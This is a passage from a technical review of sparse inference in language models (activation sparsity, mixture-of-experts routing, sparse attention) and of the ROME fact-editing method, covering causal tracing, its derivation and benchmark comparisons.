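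The claim of "negligible impact" also rests on small models and easy tests. The largest model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens, far fewer than developers usually use for a model of that size. All seven tests are multiple choice. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the 2-billion-parameter models scored 21.0% without the penalty and 21.3% with it. Both scores are close to chance, so the test could hardly have revealed any damage. None of the tests requires a long answer, where skipping neurons harmed Llama-3-8B-Instruct most. A model trained to be sparse might do better there, since it has learned to work with few neurons, but these tests can't show whether it does.

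This degree of sparsity could matter for model editing because different tokens would share far fewer neurons. If each token used a random 29 of 5,632 neurons, two tokens would share about 0.15 neurons on average, compared with 123 in the OPT-175B layer. Two prompts of 20 tokens would each use about 550 neurons and share about 54. Real overlap is probably higher, because Cetin and colleagues note that tokens in the same passage tend to activate the same neurons. Over 30% of the neurons were also dead, meaning that they did not activate once in a training step of a million tokens, so all the activity was concentrated in the rest. Adding noise to the incoming weights of dead neurons during training revived almost all of them without making the model less sparse. Cetin and colleagues did not test whether an editor could change one fact more cleanly in such a model.

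Applying the penalty from the start also seems to matter. In one run, Cetin and colleagues trained without it for 5,000 steps, then gradually increased it to fifteen times the recommended strength. The finished model still had 108 active neurons per token and ran only 1.9% faster than the dense model.

### Why 99% sparsity gives a fifth more speed

The program has to compute the whole gate to find which neurons are active, so it can skip work only in the up- and down-projections. For a vector of length $d$, attention in these models has $4d^2$ weights per layer, and each of the three feed-forward matrices has $2.75d^2$. The up- and down-projections together hold $5.5d^2$ of the layer's $12.25d^2$ weights, or 45%. Even if they took no time, the model would run at most 1.8 times as fast.

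The maximum speedup is lower in practice. With the strongest penalty that Cetin and colleagues tried, less than one neuron per layer was active on average, and forward execution was at most about 30% faster. Almost all the time must have gone to the parts that stay dense. The two skipped projections probably take up a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic, because GPUs do this kind of work fastest.

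This is because modern GPUs have special units, called tensor cores, that multiply dense blocks of numbers for many tokens at once. If every token needs its own 29 neurons, there is no dense block to multiply, so the sparse program has to use slower general-purpose units. Sparsity brought a significantly larger gain when Cetin and colleagues repeated the training test on an RTX PRO 6000, where dense multiplication takes about twice as long as on the H100 they used elsewhere.

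Sparse programs also have to track which neurons are active. A GPU computes the gate's output in tiles, each covering some of the tokens and some of the neurons. Older storage formats list a token's active neurons across the whole layer, which takes a second pass over the results after every tile is finished. Cetin and colleagues' format keeps a short list for each tile, which the program writes as soon as that tile is ready. This removes the extra pass, but the program still has to store an index beside each active neuron's value.

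The number of active neurons also varies between tokens. In many layers, the token with the most active neurons has over ten times the average. The first tokens of a passage activate many, as do informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", while fragments of web addresses activate few. This variation slows inference only a little, because the GPU can work on other tokens while it finishes one with many active neurons. But training software has to reserve memory in advance, so Cetin and colleagues give each token room for 128 active neurons and treat any token that exceeds this limit as dense.

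Their speed-ups are smaller than Deja Vu's factor of about two, but they were obtained while processing thousands of tokens together, where Deja Vu's method loses its advantage.

### Predicting zeros without training a predictor

Even for a single user, the gate is a third of the feed-forward work. Deja Vu avoided the equivalent cost with small trained networks. Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues (2026), in *SVDP*, build a predictor directly from the gate's weights, in about ten minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. It marks neuron $i$ as active when entry $i$ of

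$$ABx + b$$

is positive. The product $AB$ is a compressed copy of the gate matrix, made with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large matrix by the product of two thin ones. For ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B, whose gate has 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, the compressed copy needs less than 9% of the gate's multiplications.

The approximation shifts the outputs, so a cut-off at zero would miss many active neurons. The vector $b$ gives each neuron its own cut-off, adjusted on a few thousand tokens of sample text. On GSM8K, the full TurboSparse-Mistral model had an accuracy of 61.7%. With the best compressed gate, accuracy was 48.6% without this adjustment and 61.4% with it. The program then computes the real gate for the neurons marked active and drops any whose gate is zero.

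Serbin and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models, each about 90% sparse, that other developers had already retrained with ReLU. On an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, handling one request at a time, the models generated text up to 1.8 times as fast as the same ReLU models run in full, and lost less than one point of accuracy on average. This comparison does not measure any quality lost in the retraining.

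Here too, the speedup is smaller than the reduction in operations. In a typical setting for ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward layers need 3.8 times fewer operations, but the whole model runs only 1.64 times as fast. Attention is unchanged, and the sparse programs are less efficient than dense ones. Skipping 95% of the neurons would ideally make a feed-forward layer 20 times as fast, but the layer ran only 4.7 times as fast, even without counting the predictor's time.

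Unlike Cetin and colleagues, Serbin and colleagues had their models write full answers to mathematics and programming problems. SparseQwen2-7B fell only from 77.1% to 76.8% on GSM8K and from 64.0% to 62.8% on HumanEval. Multiple-choice scores can miss large losses on such tasks. With Deja Vu-type predictors that Serbin and colleagues trained for it, ProSparse-LLaMA2-7B slipped from 75.4% to 75.2% on easy multiple-choice science questions but dropped from 17.7% to 2.4% on HumanEval.

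### Use in released models

At least one widely available model family, Google's Gemma 3n, has layers designed for activation sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues cite it but give no figures for how much time the layers save. For existing models without such layers, they put the practical speed-up at about 1.3 to 1.5 times. Speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together, can reach up to four times without changing the output. They recommend combining activation sparsity with such methods.

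## Mixture-of-experts and sparse attention: sparsity that is part of the design

Most developers of large models now build sparsity into the architecture instead of looking for it in a finished dense model. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* that work on sparse feed-forward layers has largely converged on mixture-of-experts. Shan and colleagues describe this design as a coarse form of contextual sparsity, since the model skips whole blocks of neurons.

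### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert is a complete gated feed-forward layer with its own three matrices. The router is much smaller, with just one vector $e_j$ per expert. In the notation of Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, it first scores every expert against the token's vector, $s_j = x \cdot e_j$. It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores, the set $S$, and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

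$$g_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\ell \in S} e^{s_\ell}}$$

Only those $K$ experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs, $\sum_{j \in S} g_j v_j$.

For example, a router with eight experts and $K = 2$ might give a token scores of 0.4, 2.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2, 1.2, −1.5 and 0.6. It chooses experts 2 and 6, which have the highest scores. The exponentials of those scores are about 9.97 and 3.32, so the experts' weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If expert 2 returns (1, 0) and expert 6 returns (−1, 4), the layer's output is (0.5, 1). Expert 4 adds nothing to this output, although its score was only 0.1 below expert 6's. For this token, the GPU doesn't have to read the six unchosen experts, which hold three quarters of the layer's expert parameters.

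Like Deja Vu's predictors, the router chooses which parts of the model to run, but its task is easier. The predictors had to estimate which neurons a finished model would have used. A mixture-of-experts model runs only the chosen experts during training as well, so the router has no full computation to match.

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts get more training, so the router chooses them even more often and the rest learn little. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many GPUs and the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one. A common remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss.

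*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) relies mainly on another method, which adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score when the router picks the top $K$. After each training step, the bias falls by a small amount for overused experts and rises by the same amount for underused ones (0.001 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash). In the example, if expert 6 is overused and expert 4 is underused, the changing biases close the 0.1 gap between their scores in 50 steps, after which this token goes to expert 4. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and their weights still come from the original scores.

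Routing also seems to make training less stable. DeepSeek's developers saw sudden jumps in the loss and traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing appeared to make worse. When a jump occurs, their software returns to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily uses an older copy of the model's parameters to choose experts. They report that this works, but say they don't fully understand why.

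### How much of a 2026 model is active

The table gives the developers' own parameter counts for four models from 2026. The active share is the second column divided by the first.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share | Routed experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 |
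| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% | 4 of 128 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5.0% | 4 of 128 |

Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters for the released version of Large 4. The documentation of the October preview gave 49 billion, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). The number of experts in Large 4 comes from its model card, as reported in news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The figures for Small 4 come from Mistral's announcement of that model.

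Both developers have lowered the active share since their previous large models, from 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.1% in Mistral Large 3 (41 billion of 675 billion parameters; Mistral, 2025). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes lower still, activating 8 billion of its 748 billion parameters (1.1%) for each token of the prompt and 16 billion (2.1%) for each token it generates.

The share of parameters active for each token is higher than the share of experts used because some parts of the model run for every token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers has 384 routed experts and one always-on shared expert. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, or about 66 million weights. Together the experts hold about 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The seven experts that run in each layer, including the shared one, account for about 28 billion of the 49 billion active parameters,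 and most of the rest must be in attention.

Mixture-of-experts models are the strongest evidence that sparse inference works at scale. Companies offer trillion-parameter models that use 3% to 5% of their parameters for each token, and these models keep more of their saving under batching than Deja Vu did. If each token were routed to 6 of 384 experts at random, a batch of 64 tokens would leave about 37% of the experts unused, and a batch of 1,000 would leave practically none. With the larger batch, the GPU would have to read every expert's weights, but each expert would process only about 16 tokens, so the saving in arithmetic would remain. The GPU can also group the tokens that go to the same expert and multiply them as one dense block.

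Sparsity doesn't reduce memory needs the way it reduces computation, because all the experts have to be available at all times. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's routed experts at four bits per weight, and they still take up over 770 gigabytes. Every example in Mistral Large 4's model card uses eight GPUs, according to news.at.

None of this shows that a dense model could skip 95% of its weights, because the experts and router were trained together under a rule that allowed only a few experts per token, whereas a dense model is trained with all its weights available. The low active share also doesn't mean that the other parameters can be removed. The base versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro score almost the same on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions (82.6 and 83.1), but they score 30.1 and 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers. The most likely explanation is that much of V4-Pro's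 extra size stores facts, most of which aren't needed for any one question. However, V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of total parameters from that of active ones.

### Do experts specialise?

The evidence has been mixed on whether experts specialize by subject, such as chemistry or law, as their name suggests. Some researchers found that certain experts are more active on certain subjects, while others found that routing depends mostly on the token itself, whatever the subject. DeepSeek-V4 partly builds in this second pattern, because its first three layers use a fixed rule that selects experts based only on the token's identity.

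Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts to explain the disagreement. (This is Zhenhong Zhou, not the Zhou of *Sirius*.) They gave six models texts on mathematics, medicine and code, along with chat and Chinese text, and scored the importance of each neuron for each kind of text as

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, a_t)^2}$$

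Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $p_t$ is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the router did not choose that expert), and $w$ is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is often used and adds a lot to the output.

They then took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The difference largely remained when they compared only tokens that occur in every kind of text, so token identity doesn't explain all of it.

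The top neurons depend on the format of the text as well as its subject. Multiple-choice questions and free-form texts from the same category shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. An edit that works in one format may therefore depend on neurons that the model uses less in another.

Experts specialise much less clearly than neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that 28% to 40% of the top-ranked neurons were important for only one kind of text. Between 66% and 83% of these neurons were in a minority of experts that held more than their share of neurons for that kind of text, but those experts also held neurons for other kinds. They received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the routing for their own kind of text than for others, with the smallest difference in the oldest Qwen model. The router generally chose an expert more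 often for a kind of text if the expert held more of the neurons for it, but the correlation was only 0.16 to 0.38 after correcting for how often each expert is used overall.

An expert therefore handles a mix of domains but favors some of them, which may be why studies that looked only at routing disagreed. This makes it a poor unit for editing, because changing a whole expert to correct a medical fact would also affect code and chat. These measurements are also far too coarse to isolate a single fact. Two medical texts may share most of their top neurons because those neurons are used for medicine in general, in which case changing them would affect many medical facts at once.

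Even models trained to be sparse can work without some of their neurons. Zhou and colleagues permanently deleted the quarter of the experts' neurons that were least important across all the kinds of text, and the six models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average.

### How DeepSeek-V4 selects earlier tokens

Mixture-of-experts reduces the number of parameters used per token but does not change attention. With a million tokens of context, comparing each new token with every earlier one takes most of the computation. Context sparsity reduces that computation but still uses all the attention parameters, so it gives no direct evidence about which parameters a model needs.

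In DeepSeek-V4, about half the layers use a method called Compressed Sparse Attention. The model first merges the stored vectors of every four tokens into one entry, a weighted average that also draws on the four tokens before them. A million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small component, the indexer, then gives each entry $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,h} \cdot K_s)$$

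$K_s$ is the entry's key, a vector of 128 numbers, and $q_{t,h}$ is the query vector for head $h$ of the indexer. The weights $w_{t,h}$ depend on the current token and set how much each of the 64 heads counts. V4-Pro keeps the 1,024 entries with the highest scores, about 0.4% of the total, and runs full attention on those and on the latest 128 tokens, which it leaves uncompressed.

The indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries, so its work grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek limits the computation per entry by using short keys and four-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces the work further by reusing selections across layers and having later indexers search only a pool that an earlier one selected.

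The other layers skip the selection step. They merge each group of 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of the roughly 7,800 entries, which gives the model a coarse view of the entire text.

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses an estimated 27% of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 does, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values. V3.2 already selected tokens sparsely, so this isn't a comparison with full attention. Most of the memory saving comes from compression rather than sparse selection, because an entry that the current token doesn't use has to stay in memory in case a later token needs it.

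This sparsity is also trained. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion training tokens and switched to sparse attention only when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens in length.

### Sparse attention without training

Joshi and colleagues tested whether models that had no such training can also work with few tokens. In a position paper from May 2026, they argue that the future of inference lies in "extreme sparsity along the context dimension", and they support this with experiments on 20 models from five families. At 50-fold sparsity, each attention head reads only one fiftieth of the context for each new token. In the main result, Qwen3.5-27B tolerated up to 100-fold sparsity without loss on RULER-HARD (finding and combining information in 32,000 tokens) and AIME2025 (competition mathematics). On LOFT (answering questions from long collections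 of text) and SWE-bench (fixing real software bugs), it tolerated up to 50-fold sparsity with a small drop.

The AIME result is the most surprising, because skipping neurons made long mathematical answers worse in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 25,000 tokens per problem, and the errors did not seem to build up. However, AIME2025 has only 30 problems, and Joshi and colleagues ran this test on one model.

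Smaller models of the standard design did much worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from about 60 points to 38 on RULER-HARD at 50-fold sparsity, while the 72-billion-parameter version stayed within 3 points of its full score. Adding randomly sampled tokens to the selection recovered nearly all of the loss in small models. Qwen3.5 has an advantage because it is a hybrid in which some layers replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size running summary of the whole text, so it probably still gets information from tokens that the sparse layers leave out.

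Whether the drop on SWE-bench is small depends on which tasks are counted. On all the tasks with a recorded result, up to 114, the agent solved 61.4% with full attention, 53.1% at 5-fold sparsity and 51.8% at 50-fold. Joshi and colleagues base their claim on the 58 tasks for which all three versions produced a patch that could be tested, where the rates were 77.6%, 79.3% and 75.9%. Excluding some tasks was reasonable because the server running the sparse versions often crashed. But this also removed tasks on which the agent used up its 250 turns, which happened 4 times with full attention and 11 times at each level of sparsity. If the crashed runs had succeeded as often as runs on the 58 tasks, the overall rates would be about 67%, 66% and 62%. The paper's own projection is lower for the sparse versions, at 61% and 59%. The "50-fold" version read about 3.8% of the context because it always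 kept the first and latest 128 tokens, so its actual sparsity was closer to 26-fold.

The case against full attention also rests on a theorem showing that attention loses information. An attention head turns its weights over $N$ tokens into a vector of $d$ numbers, and if $d < N - 1$, different weights can give the same vector. For example, if three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the second gives 2, and so does splitting it evenly between the first and third. The theorem doesn't show that a few tokens are enough, since a task may need an average over the whole text.

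Joshi and colleagues also wrote GPU programs for sparse attention and compared them with FlashInfer, a widely used library for full attention. The table gives their speed relative to FlashInfer on an H100, with 128,000 tokens of context.

| Sparsity | Tokens already chosen, 1 request | Tokens already chosen, 16 requests | Including selection, 1 request | Including selection, 16 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
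| 10-fold | 1.45× | 2.21× | 0.83× | 1.31× |
| 20-fold | 2.58× | 4.35× | 1.12× | 1.82× |
| 50-fold | 5.57× | 10.54× | 1.46× | 2.46× |
| 100-fold | 10.25× | 20.09× | 1.65× | 2.81× |

The paper's headline gain of 10 times excludes the work of choosing the tokens. With a simple, untuned selector included, the gain at 50-fold sparsity is at most 2.5 times. That figure covers only attention, so the whole model would gain less. The gain grows with the number of requests, as it did when Shrestha and colleagues skipped attention heads.

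The accuracy tests used a different selector, which computes every attention score exactly and keeps the highest. This finds the right tokens but does the computation that sparsity is supposed to avoid. The speed and accuracy figures therefore come from two different systems, and a practical selector would probably miss some of the tokens that the exact one finds.

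## ROME: rewriting one fact with one matrix update

An editor has to change the parameters it finds, unlike a system such as Deja Vu. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites a fact with a single change to one matrix. Meng and colleagues built it in 2022 to test a hypothesis about how GPT-type models store facts, not as a practical way to update models on a large scale. In the best-known example, they changed GPT-J's weights slightly so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in contexts quite unlike the sentence they used for the edit.

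### Causal tracing

The first step is to find which part of the model supplies the fact. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the researchers save the vector at every token position after every layer. They also record the probability of the right answer, "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model now has little information about the subject, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
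3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but replace one later vector with its saved clean version, then let the rest of the computation continue.

If the probability of "Paris" recovers, the restored vector must carry information that the model uses to answer. The indirect effect of the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[\text{Paris}] - P_*[\text{Paris}]$$

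where $P_*$ is a probability in a run with noise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. The model computes that vector before it processes the words after the subject, such as those that ask for a location. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there.

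The restored vector is a running sum that includes both attention and feed-forward outputs, so its effect does not show which of them supplied the information. Restoring the output of a single attention block or feed-forward layer did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring ten feed-forward outputs recovered 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs recovered only 1.6. This is good evidence for the middle feed-forward layers as a group, but weak evidence about any single layer, because ten layers are about a fifth of the network.

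In a further test, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored an early vector at the subject but held the later feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. The early vector then lost its effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. The information therefore seems to become useful only after passing through the middle feed-forward layers.

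Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers add what the model has learned about the subject to its representation, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The pattern does not hold for every fact. For the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly mattered.

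They then tried edits at many combinations of layer and token. Edits at the last subject token in the middle layers worked best, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, where ROME makes its change in GPT-2 XL. (Whether tracing picks the best layer for an individual fact is a separate question.)

### Choosing the key and the value

ROME changes only the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer. This matrix maps the layer's hidden activations (the key) to the vector (the value) that the layer adds to the running sum. After the edit, $W$ should map the key for "Eiffel Tower" to a value that leads the model to output "Rome".

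To find the key $k_*$, ROME runs text ending in "Eiffel Tower" through the model and records the hidden activations at the last token. These depend partly on the words before the name, so ROME averages them over a few dozen short random prefixes. Without the prefixes, GPT-2 XL's overall score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity) fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

No one knows in advance which value will make the model answer "Rome", so ROME finds it by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ to minimise

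$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model with the trial vector inserted, $p$ is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and the $x_j$ are random prefixes. The first term rewards the answer "Rome". The second measures how much the trial vector changes the model's predictions after $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", where the model should still predict words such as "monument". The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the total falls to 0.05, which requires a probability of about 95% for "Rome". The search doesn't change any weights, and the best $z$ becomes the target value $v_*$.

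### Solving for the new matrix

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that already holds many associations. If the existing keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values the columns of $V$, they assume that $W$ minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. By the standard condition for least squares,

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should make the same error as small as possible while satisfying $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. Adding this constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, changes the condition to

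$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $VK^\top$. With $C = KK^\top$, this leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and so

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Substituting $\hat W$ into the constraint gives the formula for $\Lambda$. Its numerator is the difference between the desired value and the layer's current output.

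The assumption that $W$ solves this least-squares problem is an idealisation, since training never required it. The result holds without the assumption because the same formula gives the matrix that changes the layer's outputs for existing keys as little as possible, whatever $W$ was before.

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, so it describes which directions they commonly take. Nobody can list every key a layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys the model produced while processing Wikipedia articles. Some later papers print the formula without $C$, which amounts to assuming that keys are equally common in all directions.

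ROME's change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, which is a rank-one matrix. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so 8,000 numbers are enough to describe the change. But the change is not sparse, because it can alter all 10 million weights in the matrix.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys and values have only two entries, and that $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, so each key returns itself. The edit should make the key $k_* = (1, 0)$ return $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

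$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now returns $(0, 1)$, as intended. A neighbouring key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, returned itself before the edit and now returns $(0, 1.4)$. The key $(0, 1)$ still returns $(0, 1)$.

For any key $k$, the edit changes the output by

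$$\hat W k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction measures the overlap between $k$ and the edited key. It is 1 for the edited key, 0.6 for the neighbour and 0 for $(0, 1)$. The edit therefore changes the layer's output for other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. If the Louvre's key has an overlap of 0.6 with the Eiffel Tower's, an edit to the Eiffel Tower changes the layer's output for the Louvre by 60% as much as it does for the Eiffel Tower.

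$C$ reduces this problem for keys that are common in ordinary text. Suppose the mean square of the existing keys is ten times as large along $(0.6, 0.8)$ as at right angles to it. The table compares the resulting edit with the first one.

| Key | Output before | After, with $C$ the identity | After, with $(0.6, 0.8)$ a common direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
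| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The output for the common key now changes by only 9% of the full change, but the output for $(0, 1)$ now changes too. $C$ lowers the average damage by shifting it to key directions that rarely occur. This probably does little to protect facts about the Louvre, because its key is rare in Wikipedia text and may well resemble the Eiffel Tower's.

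The last column is also relevant to sparse inference. If each entry of a key is one neuron's activation, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have no active neurons in common. When $C$ is the identity, an edit to one does not affect the other, as sparsity in a ReLU model would suggest. With a realistic $C$, the edit also changes the outgoing weights of neurons that were inactive for the edited prompt, so it can affect another prompt even if the two share no active neurons.

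Other questions about the same subject have the highest overlap. The model processes "Eiffel Tower" before it reaches the words that follow, so the key is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", and the edited layer returns the new value for both. Only the second term of the value search protects the tower's other properties, and it uses just one short prompt.

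### How ROME compared with other methods

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change. Knowledge Neurons changes the outgoing weights of at most about ten neurons. Knowledge Editor is an earlier trained editor of the same general type as MEND.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
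|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
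| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. It lowered specificity by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J, although Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues later found much more damage using longer neighbourhood prompts. Knowledge Neurons changed by far the fewest weights and had almost no effect. This result comes from one implementation with default settings, but it is a reason not to assume that the smallest edit is also the most precise.

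On 10,000 records from the older zsRE dataset, Meng and colleagues measured 99.8% efficacy and 88.1% generalisation for ROME on GPT-2 XL, compared with 99.4% and 99.3% for a version of MEND trained on zsRE. ROME needs no such training and takes about two seconds per edit on an A6000 GPU, but it can't learn which paraphrases a dataset contains from examples.

After ROME edits, the models generated text that was mostly consistent with the new facts. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister, but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. After the same edit with MEND or Knowledge Editor, it described Millikan as a medical scientist too. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with constrained fine-tuning on 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact,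 but found it somewhat less fluent.

Some edits also affected the subject's other properties, as expected from the shared key. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model generated the claim that Microsoft had used the game for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects, so they can't detect this kind of error.

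ROME also makes new facts much more probable than the model's original ones. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 points on average. In the tracing experiment, the same model gave correct answers an average probability of only 27.0%, even on facts that Meng and colleagues had picked because it completed them correctly. A larger gap between the old value and the new one increases $\Lambda$, and every side effect grows with it. A weaker edit might therefore do less damage but reduce efficacy.

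### Why the edit works in only one direction

After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model still writes about the Colosseum when a prompt mentions the famous tower in Rome without naming the Eiffel Tower. Prompts about Paris still lead it to the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answers "French" when a prompt identifies her only by one of her films.

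This happens because ROME stored the new value under the activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower". A prompt that never contains the name is unlikely to produce a similar key at any position, so the overlap is close to zero and the layer returns nearly the same output as before. In the two-dimensional example, such a prompt is like the key $(0, 1)$ in the first edit. Low overlap keeps the edit from changing unrelated facts, such as those about the Louvre, but it also keeps the edit from affecting prompts that should reflect it, such as "the famous tower in Rome".

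Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. They write that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called BAKE to measure the problem. One of its edits makes Paris the capital of England, and the reverse test checks whether the edited model rates "Paris" above "London" after "The capital of England is". Ma and colleagues kept only cases in which the unedited model preferred the original answer, so every unedited model scores zero. They also asked each reverse question in yes-or-no form and tested a modified version of ROME called BIRD.

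| Model | ROME, edited direction | ROME, reverse | BIRD, reverse | ROME, yes-or-no | BIRD, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| GPT-J | 98.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 33.9% | 35.0% |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 33.8% | 36.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 40.8% | 42.7% |

The higher yes-or-no scores are weak evidence that the model has learned the reverse fact. After a Knowledge Neurons edit, LLaMA-2 gave the new answer in the edited direction only 46.6% of the time, yet it scored 36.7% on the yes-or-no questions. An edit can apparently turn many answers from "no" to "yes" just by disturbing the model.

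This test is demanding because the edit has to displace an existing answer. "England" has a separate key that already retrieves "London", and changing the value for "Paris" doesn't change that association.

### Attempts at a repair

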